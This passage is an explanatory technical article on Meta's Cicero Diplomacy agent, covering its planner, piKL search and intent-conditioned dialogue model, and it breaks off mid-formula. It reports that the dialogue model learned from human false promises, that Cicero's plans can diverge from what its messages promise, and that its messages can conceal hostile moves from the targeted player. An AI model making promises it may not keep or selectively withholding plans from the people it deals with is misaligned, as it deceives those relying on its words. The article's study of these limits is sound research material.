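# Meta's Cicero: a language model steered by a strategic planner

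## The game of Diplomacy and the problem Cicero was built to solve

Cicero is an artificial intelligence system that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private before they move. A team at Meta AI, the research arm of Facebook's parent company, built it and announced it in November 2022. From August to October of that year, Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league against people who had not been told they were facing a machine. It finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes the system's two main parts, a planner that works out the strategy and a dialogue model, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, that writes the messages.

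On each turn, Cicero's planner uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what the other players are likely to do, then chooses Cicero's own action in response. That action and one for the player Cicero is about to write to form the "intent", which guides the dialogue model as it writes candidate messages. A series of filters then discards messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would damage Cicero's position. Cicero replans after every message it sends or receives, because an ally's agreement or refusal changes the forecast. When the time for talking runs out, Cicero submits the last action it computed.

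### Rules and scoring

Allan Calhamer devised Diplomacy in 1954 and published it in 1959. Cicero's games followed the rules set out in the supplement to the *Science* paper on Cicero (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022). The board is a map of Europe with 75 regions, and the players control Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Thirty-four of the regions are supply centres, which count for the score. Each power starts with three or four centres and one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre. Players may build more units when they gain centres and must disband some when they lose them. A player who holds 18 centres, a majority, wins outright. All units are equally strong, and there are no dice.

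An order tells one unit to hold its place, move to an adjacent region, support another unit's hold or move, or, for a fleet, carry an army across water. A player's full set of orders for a turn is called an action. Only one unit can occupy a region, and when two units contest it, the one with more support prevails. Equal support usually leads to a standoff in which neither unit moves, so a player acting alone makes little progress.

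Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate their design with an example in which Austria wants to move its army from Vienna to Bohemia and asks Italy to support the move from Tyrolia. Suppose a German army is in Bohemia. If Austria attacks alone, the forces are equal and neither army moves. With Italy's support, the attack counts as two against one, and the German army has to retreat or disband. But Italy's order must name this exact move, so the support achieves nothing if Austria sends the Vienna army elsewhere. If Italy promises support and then orders something else, the Austrian army stays in Vienna, and Germany has seen that Austria tried to attack.

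Most of the talk in a game concerns arrangements of this kind. Before the spring and autumn moves, players hold private one-to-one conversations about anything they like, including planned orders, truces, promises for later years and which other players can be trusted. Agreements are not binding, and all players submit their orders simultaneously, so a player learns whether an ally kept a promise only when it is too late to react. Meta AI compared the game to a mixture of Risk, poker and the television show *Survivor*.

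This version with private negotiation is called full-press Diplomacy. In the no-press variant, also called gunboat, players cannot talk and can signal only through their moves. Researchers concentrated on no-press play for years because it removes language but keeps the need for allies. It is still difficult, because each unit has about 26 legal orders to choose from and one player can have as many as 17 units, so the number of possible actions in a turn often exceeds 10²⁰.

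A player who wins outright takes the whole score and the others get nothing. Far more often nobody reaches 18 centres. Cicero's games stopped at the end of 1908, eight game years after the start, and a sum-of-squares rule then divided the points. If Cᵢ is the number of centres that player i holds, the score of that player is

Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²).

If a game ends with the centres split 12, 8, 6, 4, 3, 1 and 0, the squares of those numbers add up to 270, so the leader scores 144/270, or 53%, with only 35% of the centres. The runner-up scores 24%. The rule favours players with more centres, and it also gives the leader a stake in how the others divide the rest. If the runner-up takes a centre from the third player, the leader's score falls to 52%, even though the leader has lost no centres. The seven scores always add up to 1, so the average is exactly 1/7, or about 14.3%, and a program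 that plays no better than its opponents should score about that much.

### Why self-play falls short

Chess, Go and two-player poker are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. Programs have reached superhuman strength in such games through self-play, in which a system trains by playing against copies of itself. The system typically learns a policy and a value function. A policy is a probability distribution over the actions a player might take, such as 70% for attacking Bohemia and 30% for holding still. A value function estimates each player's expected final score from a board position. The program draws promising actions from its policy, uses the value function to evaluate the positions they lead to, and updates both based on the results.

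The method works in these games because, as John von Neumann proved in 1928, a balanced two-player zero-sum game has a policy that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. An opponent who departs from best play can only hurt himself and help the program, so the program does not need information about how people play. Certain self-play algorithms will find such a policy given enough computing power and a large enough model.

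Diplomacy also divides a fixed total of points, but among seven players, so two of them can both gain at the expense of a third. To do that, they have to coordinate. In the Bohemian example, Austria could attack with Italy's support, or Italy could attack with Austria's. Either arrangement can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player does better by departing from it alone. But if each player follows a different arrangement, they may both attack and block each other, or both support an attack that nobody makes. Copies of one program will settle on some convention, but nothing in self-play steers them towards the one that people use.

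Language is the extreme case. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that an agent trained from scratch in a cooperative game with free communication would almost certainly not develop English. It might communicate well with copies of itself in a private code, but that code would be useless with an English speaker. More computing power would not help, because the agent's training would not treat the private code as an error.

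The same group had already tested how well self-play worked in Diplomacy without language. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program named DORA with no human data. They first tried it on a two-player variant, France against Austria, which keeps the map and the rules but removes the need for allies. Against top human players, DORA took 87% of the points over 26 games, or 78% after a statistical adjustment to reduce noise. It won all 13 of its games as Austria.

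The results were different with seven players. The researchers put one copy of DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program built on human games, and DORA scored 11.0%, below the even share of 14.3%. With the seats reversed, a lone SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. DORA's shortfall is modest, about two standard errors, and it scored 22.8% among six copies of a weaker program, so skill seems to make up for some of the mismatch with the other players. The researchers also trained DORA a second time, by the same method but from a different random starting point, and set a single copy from each run among six from the other. The lone copies scored 7.5% and 3.2%. These scores are harder to attribute to skill, since both programs had the same design, and the two had apparently learned incompatible ways of cooperating.

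Those opponents were all machines, and SearchBot is only a stand-in for human players. But the later *Science* paper reports that self-play of this kind also did poorly in games with several people. Six-player poker is an exception, where self-play from scratch reached superhuman strength. The Cicero team suggests this is because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate.

Starting from human play and letting self-play improve on it helps a good deal. In the 2021 experiments, a program that began with networks trained on human games scored 36.3% against six SearchBots. But Bakhtin and colleagues froze the human-trained policy that proposed actions during training, and they stopped the training early. Their 2022 work on no-press play found that self-play with only a human starting point could still drift away from conventions compatible with human play. Human data has to constrain the training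 throughout if the program is to remain a usable ally.

### Why copying people falls short too

The opposite approach is imitation learning, also called behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict what humans did in recorded games. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) used it in *No Press Diplomacy* to build DipNet, a neural network trained on more than 150,000 human games. They then trained a second version further through self-play. Both versions beat the popular rule-based programs of the time.

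A model trained to imitate human players learns their conventions, but it tends to play worse than those players, in chess and Go as well as in Diplomacy. One likely reason in Diplomacy is that orders work only in exact combinations, so an action with one wrong support order may be worth very little even if the model predicted the rest correctly.

The 2021 experiments give an idea of how much a program can improve on imitation alone. SearchBot also learned its policy and value function from human games, but it searches one turn ahead for a better move before acting. A single SearchBot among six DipNets scored 49.4%, while a single DipNet among six SearchBots scored 0.8%. Rebuilding either program on a newer network design barely changed the gap, so the search probably accounts for most of it.

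Conversation adds a further difficulty, because a model trained only on human games may, as Bakhtin and colleagues warn, learn spurious correlations between what players say and what they do. People mostly ask for moves that the other player has some reason to make, so requests in the records often predict what that player does. A model that has learned only this pattern might predict that a player will comply with a request that would ruin him, because it has no independent way to check whether the move is good for him.

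Cicero's designers therefore needed a method that searches for strong actions while staying close to human habits. They used piKL, a planning algorithm that seeks a higher score but is penalized for departing from a policy trained to imitate human play. Shortly before Cicero appeared, Bakhtin and colleagues used an extended version of piKL, in both training and play, to produce a program named Diplodocus. They tested it in a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. In every game that included a program, it played against six anonymous people. Two versions of Diplodocus achieved the highest average scores among participants who played more than two games.

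The remaining problem was negotiation. Earlier Diplomacy programs that negotiated had mostly used structured protocols, with set forms for proposing an alliance, a peace treaty or a specific order. In the human league, Cicero had to use ordinary English, and it sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. Many of these concerned exact plans, and naming one wrong province can ruin a joint attack. A player who receives a confusing message may ask for an explanation, which is even harder to write, or may offer the alliance to someone else. Players also know that promises are not binding, so Cicero had to allow for allies who would break their word and allies who doubted Cicero's.

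### Tool AI and agent AI

Cicero's planner computes an action as a separate step before the system submits any orders, and AI safety researchers and critics had already debated this kind of separation. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. In his account, an extract of which was reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data they have. A tool AI then summarises the calculation for a person, who decides what to do with it, while an agent AI carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. He argued that programmers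 can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution, and that a highly capable tool AI would be far safer than an agent because it would have no reason to deceive its user. *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, a response from the Singularity Institute's side, disputed the distinction and recast such tools as "non-self-modifying planning Oracles".

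## How the dialogue model learned to speak for a given plan

Cicero's dialogue model has to turn the planner's orders into a message that a person with the same plans might send. Records of human games contain messages and moves, but not the plan behind each message. The team therefore had to infer a plan for each of nearly 13 million messages before it could train a model to follow a plan.

### The base model and the game records

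The team started from R2C2, a language model that colleagues at Facebook AI Research had built for chatbots that search the internet. Its encoder reads the whole input, and its decoder writes the output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Shuster, Komeili and colleagues trained R2C2 on Reddit discussions and about 100 billion tokens of other text (*Language Models that Seek for Knowledge*, 2022). They used the method from *BART* (2019), which corrupts a document and trains the model to recover the original. In the Reddit part, the model had to produce a comment from the thread leading up to it, which is similar to writing the next message in a negotiation.

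With 2.7 billion parameters, R2C2 was small even for 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a chatbot in three sizes. The smallest used R2C2, and the largest had 175 billion parameters.

The Diplomacy data came from 125,261 games played online at webDiplomacy.net. Of these, 40,408 included dialogue, with 12,901,662 messages, or about 319 per game. The team held back 20,563 messages for validation and trained on the rest for 100,000 steps on 256 graphics processors. The site removed account names and personal details before sharing the data, and the team agreed not to publish the messages. Researchers can request the trained model files, according to the copy of the project's code notes on Ecosyste.ms. However, outsiders cannot repeat the dialogue model's training without the human games.

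The model receives all its information as text. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, list these inputs:

- the writer's conversations with all six other players up to that moment;
- the units and supply centres on the board, the orders of previous turns and any votes for a draw;
- the game's settings, such as the length of a turn and the scoring rule;
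- the writer's rating, the current turn and the time since the last message;
- the intent, which consists of planned orders for the writer and the recipient.

They also print a made-up training example in which Turkey writes to Austria in the autumn of 1902. Turkey's planned orders move its fleet from the Aegean Sea to the Ionian Sea, and Austria's include support for that move from the fleet in Greece. The message the model must predict asks Austria for support into the Ionian, because Turkey cannot allow Italy in the Aegean. The intent contains seven other orders for the same turn that the message does not mention, since an intent is a whole plan for two players and a message usually concerns only part of it.

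The input can hold 2,048 tokens, twice R2C2's original limit, and the system cuts off anything beyond that.

### Why the intent works as a control

The writer's rating is a simple example of an input that steers the model. It runs from 1 to 5, with 5 for roughly the top 20% of players. In training, each message came with its writer's rating, so the model could learn how the messages of strong and weak players differ. During Cicero's games, the team always set the rating to 5, and the model imitated the stronger players.

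The intent works in the same way but carries far more information. Without it, training is ordinary imitation. Let x be the input, y the message that a person actually sent, and yₖ the k-th token of that message. Training adjusts the model to minimise

−Σₖ log p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

Each term in the training loss gets smaller as the model assigns a higher probability to the token the person wrote next. A model trained this way might propose attacking Germany when the planner has chosen an alliance with Germany, because many people in that position would have proposed the attack.

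The team's solution was to add the intent, z, to the information on which each prediction depends:

−Σₖ log p(yₖ | x, z, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

In training, the plan z describes the orders that go with a message somebody has already written. During play, the planner supplies z first, and the model then writes the kind of message that accompanied such orders in the human data. The model needs no change because the plans inferred for training have the same form as the planner's. In an example from Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022), Cicero is playing France and the plan has England supporting a French move into Burgundy. Cicero might then ask whether England is willing to give that support this turn.

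In principle, this arrangement lets Cicero do better than the human players whose language it learned, because its proposals can come from a planner that has compared many possible actions. The arrangement also spares the dialogue model most of the work of learning which moves are legal and which are good.

This training depends on how closely the plans used as labels match the content of the messages. If they had little to do with each other, the model could not reduce its errors by using z and would learn to ignore it. The planner's choice of plan would then have little effect on the text.

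### What counts as an intent

Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent of a message as the most likely set of actions that the sender and recipient will take if no further dialogue occurs after the recipient gets it. The set covers the current turn and those that follow, up to and including the next turn in which units move. The definition therefore concerns a message's probable effect on the board and requires no theory of what the sender was thinking.

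Although the orders that the two players later submitted are available for every turn and need no extra model, labeling the data with them can misrepresent a message for two reasons.

One problem is that players lie. Suppose England promises to support a French army in Belgium and then attacks it. If the label consists of the orders England submitted, the training data pairs a plan to attack Belgium with a friendly offer of support. A model trained on many such pairs would learn to lie as human players do, writing friendly offers when given hostile plans.

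The other is that plans change as people talk. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, England asks whether France would like the fleet in the North Sea to support Belgium. France declines because the unit in Belgium is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move instead. The submitted orders fit England's last message but not its opening question, which was about supporting a unit that stays where it is. A model trained on the submitted orders would have to connect that question with a move to Holland that nobody had yet mentioned.

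### Labelling the messages

To get better labels, the team trained a separate model to predict actions from dialogue. They started with a version of BART that they had trained to predict Diplomacy messages. The model received the board, the earlier orders and the conversations, and wrote a player's orders for the current turn and the next few as a line of text. The team then took steps to make the model's predictions reflect what players wrote in their messages, even when they later did something else.

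For lies, the team tried to remove the worst cases from the action-prediction model's training data. Nobody had marked which messages in the data were false, so the team looked for signs of a lie in what a player might say afterwards. If England breaks its promise over Belgium, France is more likely to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The team compiled a set M of messages like this. It then used a dialogue model trained without intents to calculate how likely they were, given what had been said and what the players had then done. The lie score of turn t is

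maxᵢ,ⱼ Σₘ P(player i sends m to player j | sₜ₊₁, Dₜ),

where the sum runs over the complaints m in M, Dₜ is the dialogue of turn t, and sₜ₊₁ is the state of the game at the start of the next turn. The sum combines the different wordings of the complaint, and the maximum picks out the pair of players for whom a complaint is most likely. The complaint need not appear in the game record. The team removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores and called the remainder the "truthful" subset.

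The score is only a rough measure of lying. It can detect a lie only if the victim could discover it by the next turn and would be likely to object. A false report about a private conversation with Italy, for example, might never be discovered. A player who honestly changed plans could also draw the same complaint as a liar. The 5% figure is a cut-off and does not estimate how often people lie.

*It Takes Two to Lie*, an earlier study of Diplomacy by Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, measured deception more directly. They collected 17,289 messages for which the sender recorded whether the message was meant to be truthful and the recipient recorded whether it seemed so. The senders' labels capture intended deception, which Cicero's lie score can only estimate from what happened afterward. But Cicero's training set was roughly 750 times larger, and nobody could ask its players what they had meant.

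The team limited which messages the action-prediction model could read so that later changes of plan wouldn't affect its predictions. When the model labelled a message from player A to player B, its input ended at that message. To predict A's orders, it read every message A had sent or received. To predict B's orders, it read only the conversation between A and B, as a signal that B was coordinating with A alone.

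The team then added two invented messages to the end of the conversation, one from each player, both reading "I've entered those orders." Many messages are proposals, and a prediction made right after a proposal would depend partly on how likely the other player was to accept. The invented confirmations led the model to predict orders as though both players had agreed. The label for England's question about Belgium now has the North Sea fleet supporting Belgium and the unit in Belgium holding. The label for England's later message has both players carrying out the move to Holland.

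This goes a little further than the formal definition. A proposal receives a label in which the recipient complies, even when refusal is more likely if the conversation ends there. This helps with training because the planner has to be able to call for a message that makes a request, and the label has to describe that request.

The lie score affected only the data used to train the action-prediction model. That model then labelled every message in the dialogue data, and the dialogue model trained on all of them apart from the validation set. The dialogue model therefore still learned from false promises, but the aim was to label each one with the orders it promised, as if the sender had meant it. This may not be enough to make the agent honest, since the planner can settle on different orders after a message is sent.

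To check the labels, the authors marked by hand the orders in 194 messages. For example, "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" corresponds to an order for the army in Munich to move to Burgundy. They then counted how often the predicted actions included the marked orders. For a basic version of the action-prediction model, the rate was 77%. Starting from a model already trained to predict Diplomacy dialogue raised this to 87%, the invented confirmations raised it to 93%, and the restriction to the truthful subset raised it to 97%.

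That agreement is high, but on a test of this size the last improvement amounts to about eight messages. That improvement is also the main evidence that the lie score worked, though it is indirect, because the test measures the quality of the labels and not the detection of lies. The test provides little information about messages that name no order, such as flattery or vague threats. A label also passes if it includes the marked orders, even if the rest of the plan is wrong.

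### How much the intents improved the messages

Bakhtin and colleagues compared three versions of the dialogue model. One received only the conversations, another also received the state of the game, and the full version received the intent as well. Two expert players rated messages from each version in 126 situations. They judged whether each message fitted the board, whether it fitted the plan for the next actions, and whether it was notably good by the standard of an average human player. The messages had not passed through Cicero's filters.

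| Information given to the model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% | 8.02 |
| + state of the game | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 7.94 |
| + intent (Cicero) | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% | 7.70 |

Adding the game state made 28 more of the 126 messages consistent with the board, while adding the intent made only four more consistent. The intent helped more with fitting the plan, as one would hope, since its purpose is to make the text follow the plan. It made 12 more messages fit, leaving nine that did not. Even when the model received only the conversations, three quarters of its messages fitted the plan, presumably because many messages commit the writer to very little and many plans are easy to guess.

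The increase in high-quality messages is less certain. Their number rose from 37 without the intent to 47 with it, but a difference of ten in a sample this small could plausibly be due to chance. Even in the full version, nearly two thirds of the messages did not receive the highest rating.

Both raters were authors of the paper. They knew a model had written every message but not which version, so they could not simply favour the full system. However, they had picked "interesting" situations from human games, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary turns.

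Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the messages that people really sent, without relying on anyone's judgement, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The intent reduced perplexity by 0.24, three times as much as the game state did. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was using the intents, which seems right. It is weaker evidence that the model understood the game any better, because the labelling model was given each message before it produced the label, so the intent partly summarises the text that the dialogue model has to predict.

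None of these tests involved a person deciding whether to cooperate with Cicero. In a Reddit Q&A in December 2022, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, described control through intents as critical to the research and confirmed that the team had never tested a language model without intents against people. The team expected such a model to be easy to recognise as a machine and to frustrate other players, who would then be unlikely to cooperate. Those are reasonable grounds for not running the experiment, but the effect of intents on human opponents remains unmeasured. Researchers who later studied Cicero in games with people were less impressed by its messages, and USC Information Sciences Institute's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* quotes the view that they are "not reflective of what it's actually doing".

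### One position, three plans

Bakhtin and colleagues show the effect of intents with a position in which Cicero plays England and a fleet can carry its army in Edinburgh across the sea. They gave the dialogue model three different plans and had it write to France, Germany and Russia for each one.

In one plan, England convoys an army to Belgium with French and German support and takes Norway in a way that does not threaten Russia. The model generates the message "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" for France and a request that Germany support the same convoy. Its message to Russia is that England may have a shot at Belgium and would want help getting into Denmark the following year.

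In another plan, the army goes to Norway and a fleet enters the Barents Sea, a hostile move towards Russia. The model no longer asks for support in Belgium. It asks France what the plan for Belgium is, and tells Germany about both the convoy and the Barents Sea. It tells Russia only that it moved to Edinburgh to keep its options open, and asks whether an army in Norway would be a problem.

In the remaining plan, England also moves the army to Norway, but supports France into Belgium to keep Germany out. The model therefore offers France that support. It cheerfully remarks to Germany on the three units Germany may be able to build, without mentioning England's part in preventing this. The message to Russia is identical to the one under the plan with the Barents Sea attack.

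The example shows that changing the orders changes the requests and offers in the model's messages, but the orders don't fully determine what the messages say. Under the hostile plan, the message to Russia is consistent with the intent, since England does plan to put an army in Norway, but it omits the move that Russia would most like to know about. The message to Germany mentions that move, although nothing in the intent specifies that Germany should be told and Russia should not.

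### What an intent cannot express

An intent cannot specify that the model should reveal one order and conceal another. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this limited Cicero's control over when to disclose information, ask a question or explain its actions. The model can still do all of this, because people do it in the training data, but the planner cannot trigger it.

When the model asked Germany to support the convoy to Belgium, it added that France would fall now that Italy had turned aggressive. The intent contained the orders for the convoy and the support but no argument for them, so the model supplied one by imitating the way people argue. Brown and colleagues report that it was often poor at explaining a complicated set of actions. It also tended to be off by one or two when it counted armies or territories.

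The format covers only two players and a short period. It cannot represent an order Cicero wants a third player to give, so the planner cannot directly request a message proposing that Italy and Austria attack Turkey together while Cicero stays out. The format contains a single action for each player, so it also cannot represent a conditional offer, in which Cicero's orders depend on which of two things the recipient does. An alliance meant to last several years appears only as the orders the allies would give over the next turn or two.

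During development, the team considered richer intents that would have let the planner direct a message towards particular orders, include the actions of third parties or set a tone. The team decided against them because they would have been harder to infer from human messages and harder for the planner to choose. The model would also have been more likely to receive combinations unlike anything in its training data, for which its output is less reliable.

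The team could partly control tone through the conversation history, because the model tends to continue in the style of the conversation so far. The first message of a game has no history to follow, so Diplomacy experts wrote a stock of good opening messages, and the system inserted two of them as if Cicero had already sent them to other players. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, raters preferred the message written with this help in 73% of cases. The inserted messages affected the style of the new message, while the intent still determined what it proposed.

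Hostile plans were harder to handle. People seldom warn a neighbour they are about to attack, and if they send a friendly message instead, the labelling method is designed to give that message a friendly intent. The training data therefore contains few messages labelled with an attack on the recipient. But during play the planner always gave the dialogue model the action Cicero really intended for the current turn, even when that was an attack on the recipient. The model then had to write from a kind of intent that was rare in its training data, and its message might reveal which territory Cicero was about to attack. The team relied on the message filters to catch such messages.

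## How the planner predicts other players and chooses a move

The planner produces the intents that steer the dialogue model. To choose Cicero's action, it first predicts what the other six players will do. It starts with a model trained to imitate human players, which takes the board and Cicero's conversations as input and assigns a probability to each possible action. This model captures much of how people's messages relate to their actions, but any player who can message Cicero can mislead it by lying.

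Brown and colleagues demonstrate this with a position in which the program plays England. At first the imitation model assigns a probability of about 94% to England convoying an army to Norway, the natural continuation of its opening. Russia would much prefer the army to land in Belgium, and thanks England for agreeing to convoy it there, although England has not agreed to this. The same model then assigns a probability of 85% to the convoy to Belgium.

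The researchers say the model has confused cause and effect. People usually thank each other for an agreement only when they have made one, so the thanks and the agreed move appear together in the game records because the agreement produces both. The model learns only the association, so a message of thanks shifts its prediction even when there was no agreement. Meta AI gives a similar case, in which a player tells the program he is glad it agreed to move its unit out of Paris. A program that only imitates might then leave Paris, even if this is an obvious blunder.

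A program that relied only on imitation would also predict that its own false thanks would work on other players, because the imitation model doesn't check whether a move is good for the player making it. Cicero's planner adds this check with piKL.

### The trade-off in piKL

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced piKL for Diplomacy without dialogue. The algorithm assumes that each player tries to score well while staying close to what people usually do. Player i's policy πᵢ is supposed to maximise

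Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here uᵢ is the player's expected score when the other players follow the policies π₋ᵢ. The anchor policy τᵢ is the imitation model's prediction for this player, and the anchor strength λ sets how much departures from it cost. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a)).

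The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more weight on actions that are unlikely under τ. If a player is certain to take a particular action, the divergence is 0.22 when that action's anchor probability is 0.8, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Multiplying the divergence by λ gives a penalty in points, where 1 is the whole score of a game.

If the other players' policies were fixed, the best policy would have a simple form:

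π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ).

Q(a) is the expected score from action a, and ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The formula multiplies the human probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's expected score. If one action's expected score is λ higher than another's, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7. That takes an advantage of almost a third of the game's total score when λ is 0.3, but only a hundredth when λ is 0.01.

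In a real turn the other players are also choosing their responses, so piKL repeats the calculation many times. On iteration t, it works out each action's value against the other players' current policies and uses the formula to obtain a new response, pₜ. It then adds this to a running average:

πₜ = ((t − 1)/t) · πₜ₋₁ + (1/t) · pₜ.

The first response has full weight in the average, and the hundredth has a weight of only 1%. Bakhtin and colleagues note that the process provably converges to an equilibrium under the modified utilities, in which each player's policy is the best available once the penalty for departing from the anchor is included.

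If the anchor gives every action the same probability, the result is a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players make mistakes but make worse mistakes less often. piKL adds information about which actions people favour in the first place.

### A toy example

Suppose Cicero has to predict whether a neighbour will keep a promise not to attack. The numbers in this example are invented. The anchor policy, which takes the promise into account, assigns a probability of 0.8 to keeping it and 0.2 to attacking. The neighbour's expected score is 0.14, roughly an even share, if he keeps the promise and 0.17 if he attacks. For simplicity, these scores stay fixed during the calculation.

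Under the anchor policy, the odds of an attack are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. piKL multiplies these odds by exp(0.03/λ). At λ = 0.3, the factor is 1.1 and the predicted chance of an attack is about 22%, close to the anchor's 20%. At λ = 0.03, the factor is 2.7 and the chance is 40%. At λ = 0.01, the factor is 20 and the chance is 83%.

Cicero's planner forecasts what the sender of a message will do from what people usually do after such a message and how much the sender would gain by doing something else. A promise therefore counts for more when the sender would lose little by keeping it than when the sender would lose a lot, even if the wording is the same. The planner has no separate component that labels messages as lies.

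### How well piKL predicts people

Jacob and colleagues first looked at chess and Go, where a common search method already makes a similar trade-off. They added a small amount of search to a chess model trained to imitate players rated around 1900. Its accuracy in predicting such players' moves rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. The gain was small, but it came with much stronger play, which might have been expected to look less human. Search probably improved the predictions because good players plan ahead too.

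In no-press Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues tested piKL's predictions on 226 human games and measured its strength against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders about as accurately as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, which gave the search only a little human guidance, piKL was less accurate than imitation, but it was about 6% more accurate than search without an anchor and scored about 5% more.

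Later accounts describe these results somewhat generously. Brown and colleagues include Diplomacy among the games in which piKL models strong human players better than imitation does. But Jacob and colleagues report no clear improvement in accuracy in Diplomacy, unlike in chess and Go. They showed that a program can play Diplomacy much better than the imitation model without predicting people any worse. Their games had no dialogue, so they also could not test how well piKL copes with misleading messages.

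### A range of player types

Using a single λ means modeling all players as equally attached to human habits. It also makes the predicted odds of an action fall exponentially as its expected value drops, which is too rigid if some people play carefully and others do not. For the no-press program Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single number with a probability distribution. On each iteration, the algorithm draws a λ for each player and uses it to compute that player's response. They named this version DiL-piKL, for "distributional lambda".

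The distribution can be read as a population of player types. Players with a high λ mostly follow convention, while those with a low λ look for the best move, and nobody knows in advance which type an opponent is. Diplodocus used this mixture to model all players but played with a low λ itself, so it could predict ordinary human behaviour from others without copying their weaker moves.

A simpler design is to train a program to play the best response to the imitation policy. The Diplodocus team built one, BRBot, and entered it in the same tournament with human players. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% and 26% over 50 games each, compared with 23% for BRBot and 13% for DORA, the program trained without human data. The standard errors were about four points, so the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot could be due to chance. In a larger test among computer players, however, Diplodocus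 scored 28% to 29% and BRBot 18%, with errors of about one point. The team's explanation is that people are less likely to make very bad moves than the imitation policy suggests, so a program trained to exploit that policy expects more blunders than people make.

Cicero adopted this method. According to Brown and colleagues, it draws λ from six equally likely values between 0.001 and 0.3, each about three times the one before. In the toy example, averaging over all six values gives a 62% chance that the neighbour attacks. If attacking gained him only 0.003 instead of 0.03, the chance would be 35%.

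The team then scaled these λ values according to how volatile the position is. The planner runs 100 quick simulations up to the next round of moves and measures how much a player's estimated score varies among them. If the standard deviation is 0.05, which is typical of the start of a game, the λ values stay almost the same. If it is 0.1, they double, and in a position where little can change, they fall to as little as a fifth. The team chose this scaling because they had informally observed that people seem to care less about a given difference in score when the position is volatile. They also multiplied every λ by ten on the first turn, so that Cicero would expect, and play, the variety of openings that people use.

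### From conversations to a short list of actions

At the start of planning, the anchor policy comes from a language model that the team trained to predict all seven players' orders from one player's point of view. When Cicero plays England, for example, the model can use England's conversation with Austria to predict Austria's orders, but it has no access to what Austria and Italy have said to each other.

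A turn has too many possible actions for the planner to evaluate them all, so it makes a short list for each player. It first samples 30 actions from the anchor policy. Sampling from this policy is slow and would miss good moves that people rarely play, so the planner also draws up to 1,024 samples from a faster policy, which was trained through self-play and does not use the dialogue. It keeps the 30 actions that are most likely under the faster policy. The planner then computes how likely these are under the anchor policy and keeps the 35 most likely of the combined 60.

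The anchor model has more influence than λ alone would give it. The rest of the search compares only the 35 actions on the list, so it cannot choose a strong move that was left off because the anchor model ranked it too low. But the additional samples give unusual moves a better chance of making the list than imitation alone would.

### One forecast for each pair

Diplodocus ran its search for all seven players at once. Cicero could not simply do the same, because each conversation is private. Suppose Cicero, playing Italy, talks to Austria about a move to Venice. In a search where all the players respond to each other's plans, France would adjust to this move even though it knows nothing about the conversation.

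Cicero instead runs a separate search with each of the other six players. For a search with France, the planner computes anchor policies for Cicero and France from the board, the recent orders and the conversation between the two. It then runs 256 iterations of DiL-piKL, each of which goes roughly as follows:

1. The planner draws a λ for Cicero and another for France, and samples an action for each from the corresponding policies.
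2. The fast policy from self-play fills in plausible actions for the remaining five players, given what Cicero and France are doing.
3. A simulator carries out all the orders, and the value function estimates the final scores of Cicero and France from the resulting position.
4. The planner uses these estimates to update the values of the actions and the two policies.

The final policy for France is Cicero's forecast of what France will do. The search also produces a policy for Cicero, which represents what France might reasonably expect Cicero to do. The planner does not use this policy to choose Cicero's move. Cicero's λ varies in this search because France cannot know which type of player Cicero is.

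### Allowing for agreements Cicero cannot see

The six searches produce six separate forecasts, but the other players' moves are not independent. In an example from Brown and colleagues, Germany may have privately agreed to support a French move to either Munich or the Ruhr. Cicero does not know which, but it can still expect Germany to support whichever move France makes.

Suppose the planner predicts that France is equally likely to move to either place and Germany is equally likely to support either move. If it treated these choices as independent, it would calculate that the support matches the move only half the time, and would greatly underestimate the attack.

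To correct for this, the planner samples 1,000 combinations of actions from the separate forecasts and gives each combination a the weight

w(a) = P(a) / Πⱼ P(aⱼ).

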